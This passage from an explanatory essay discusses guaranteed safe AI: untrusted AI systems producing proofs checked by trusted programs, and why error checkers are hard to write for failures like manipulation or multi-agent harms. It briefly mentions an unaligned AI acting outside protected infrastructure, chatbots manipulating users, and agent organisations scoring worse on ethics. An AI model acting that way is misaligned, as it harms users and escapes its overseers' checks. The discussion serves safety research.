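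Steve Omohundro, another co-author, proposed a more limited goal in his reply to Dickson in the essay's discussion. Omohundro argues that developers don't need to verify arbitrary software because they can design systems that can be verified. The immediate aim is to protect infrastructure, for example by proving that a computer chip never leaks its cryptographic keys to a specified class of attackers. An untrusted AI system could produce the designs and proofs, and a trusted program would check the proofs. This would be a partial solution because, as another commenter pointed out, an unaligned AI system could act outside the protected infrastructure.

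### Writing the error checker

Every complexity result about verification assumes that an error checker exists, but nobody knows how to write one for many of the failures people fear most. A proof of P = NP with a practical algorithm would make the zero-error question easy for ReLU networks, but it would not help define failures such as manipulation.

Another commenter on Dickson's essay gives an example from software, where the whole environment is exact code. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. It is much harder to prove that the program never sends a harmless-looking series of requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database, because the specification would have to describe every way any other system could fail. The problem is harder in biology, and harder still with people. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed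 Safe AI* asks how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or a specification that rules out exploiting it.

The requirements in the table differ in whether an error checker exists and in what remains difficult if it does.

| Requirement | Error checker | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A program sorts lists correctly | A few lines of code | Almost none, since it can check every output |
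| A robot arm never hits a person | A formula, given a model of how the arm and the person move | Computation and the accuracy of the model |
| A DNA synthesiser never makes a listed pathogen | A comparison with the list | Dangerous sequences that are not on the list |
| A chatbot never manipulates its users | None | Defining the error |

Großmann divides the problem of defining the target into three parts: deciding which values the system should follow, finding out what humans want and what the consequences of an action will be, and dealing with changes in both over time. In one of Großmann's examples, an AI system helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind, which is harmless according to everything known at the time. Then a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same help becomes dangerous. No checker could have reported an error when the system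 gave its answer, because the pathogen had not yet appeared.

Combining many people's requirements can also rule out every possible behaviour. Yao notes that this can happen even if each person objects to only a few behaviours. For example, if ten groups each rule out a different tenth of all behaviours, none are left. This isn't inevitable, since people agree about many dangers. Großmann cites a proposal by Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling to use principles that come from a fair process instead of looking for a single correct set of values, though someone then has to design that process.

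Even a good checker for one model may miss errors that only a group of models can make. Großmann cites an experiment in which organisations of AI agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. If the harm comes from how the agents' actions combine, every individual output can pass its check. A checker for the group would need all the agents' actions as input and a rule for which combined outcomes count as errors.
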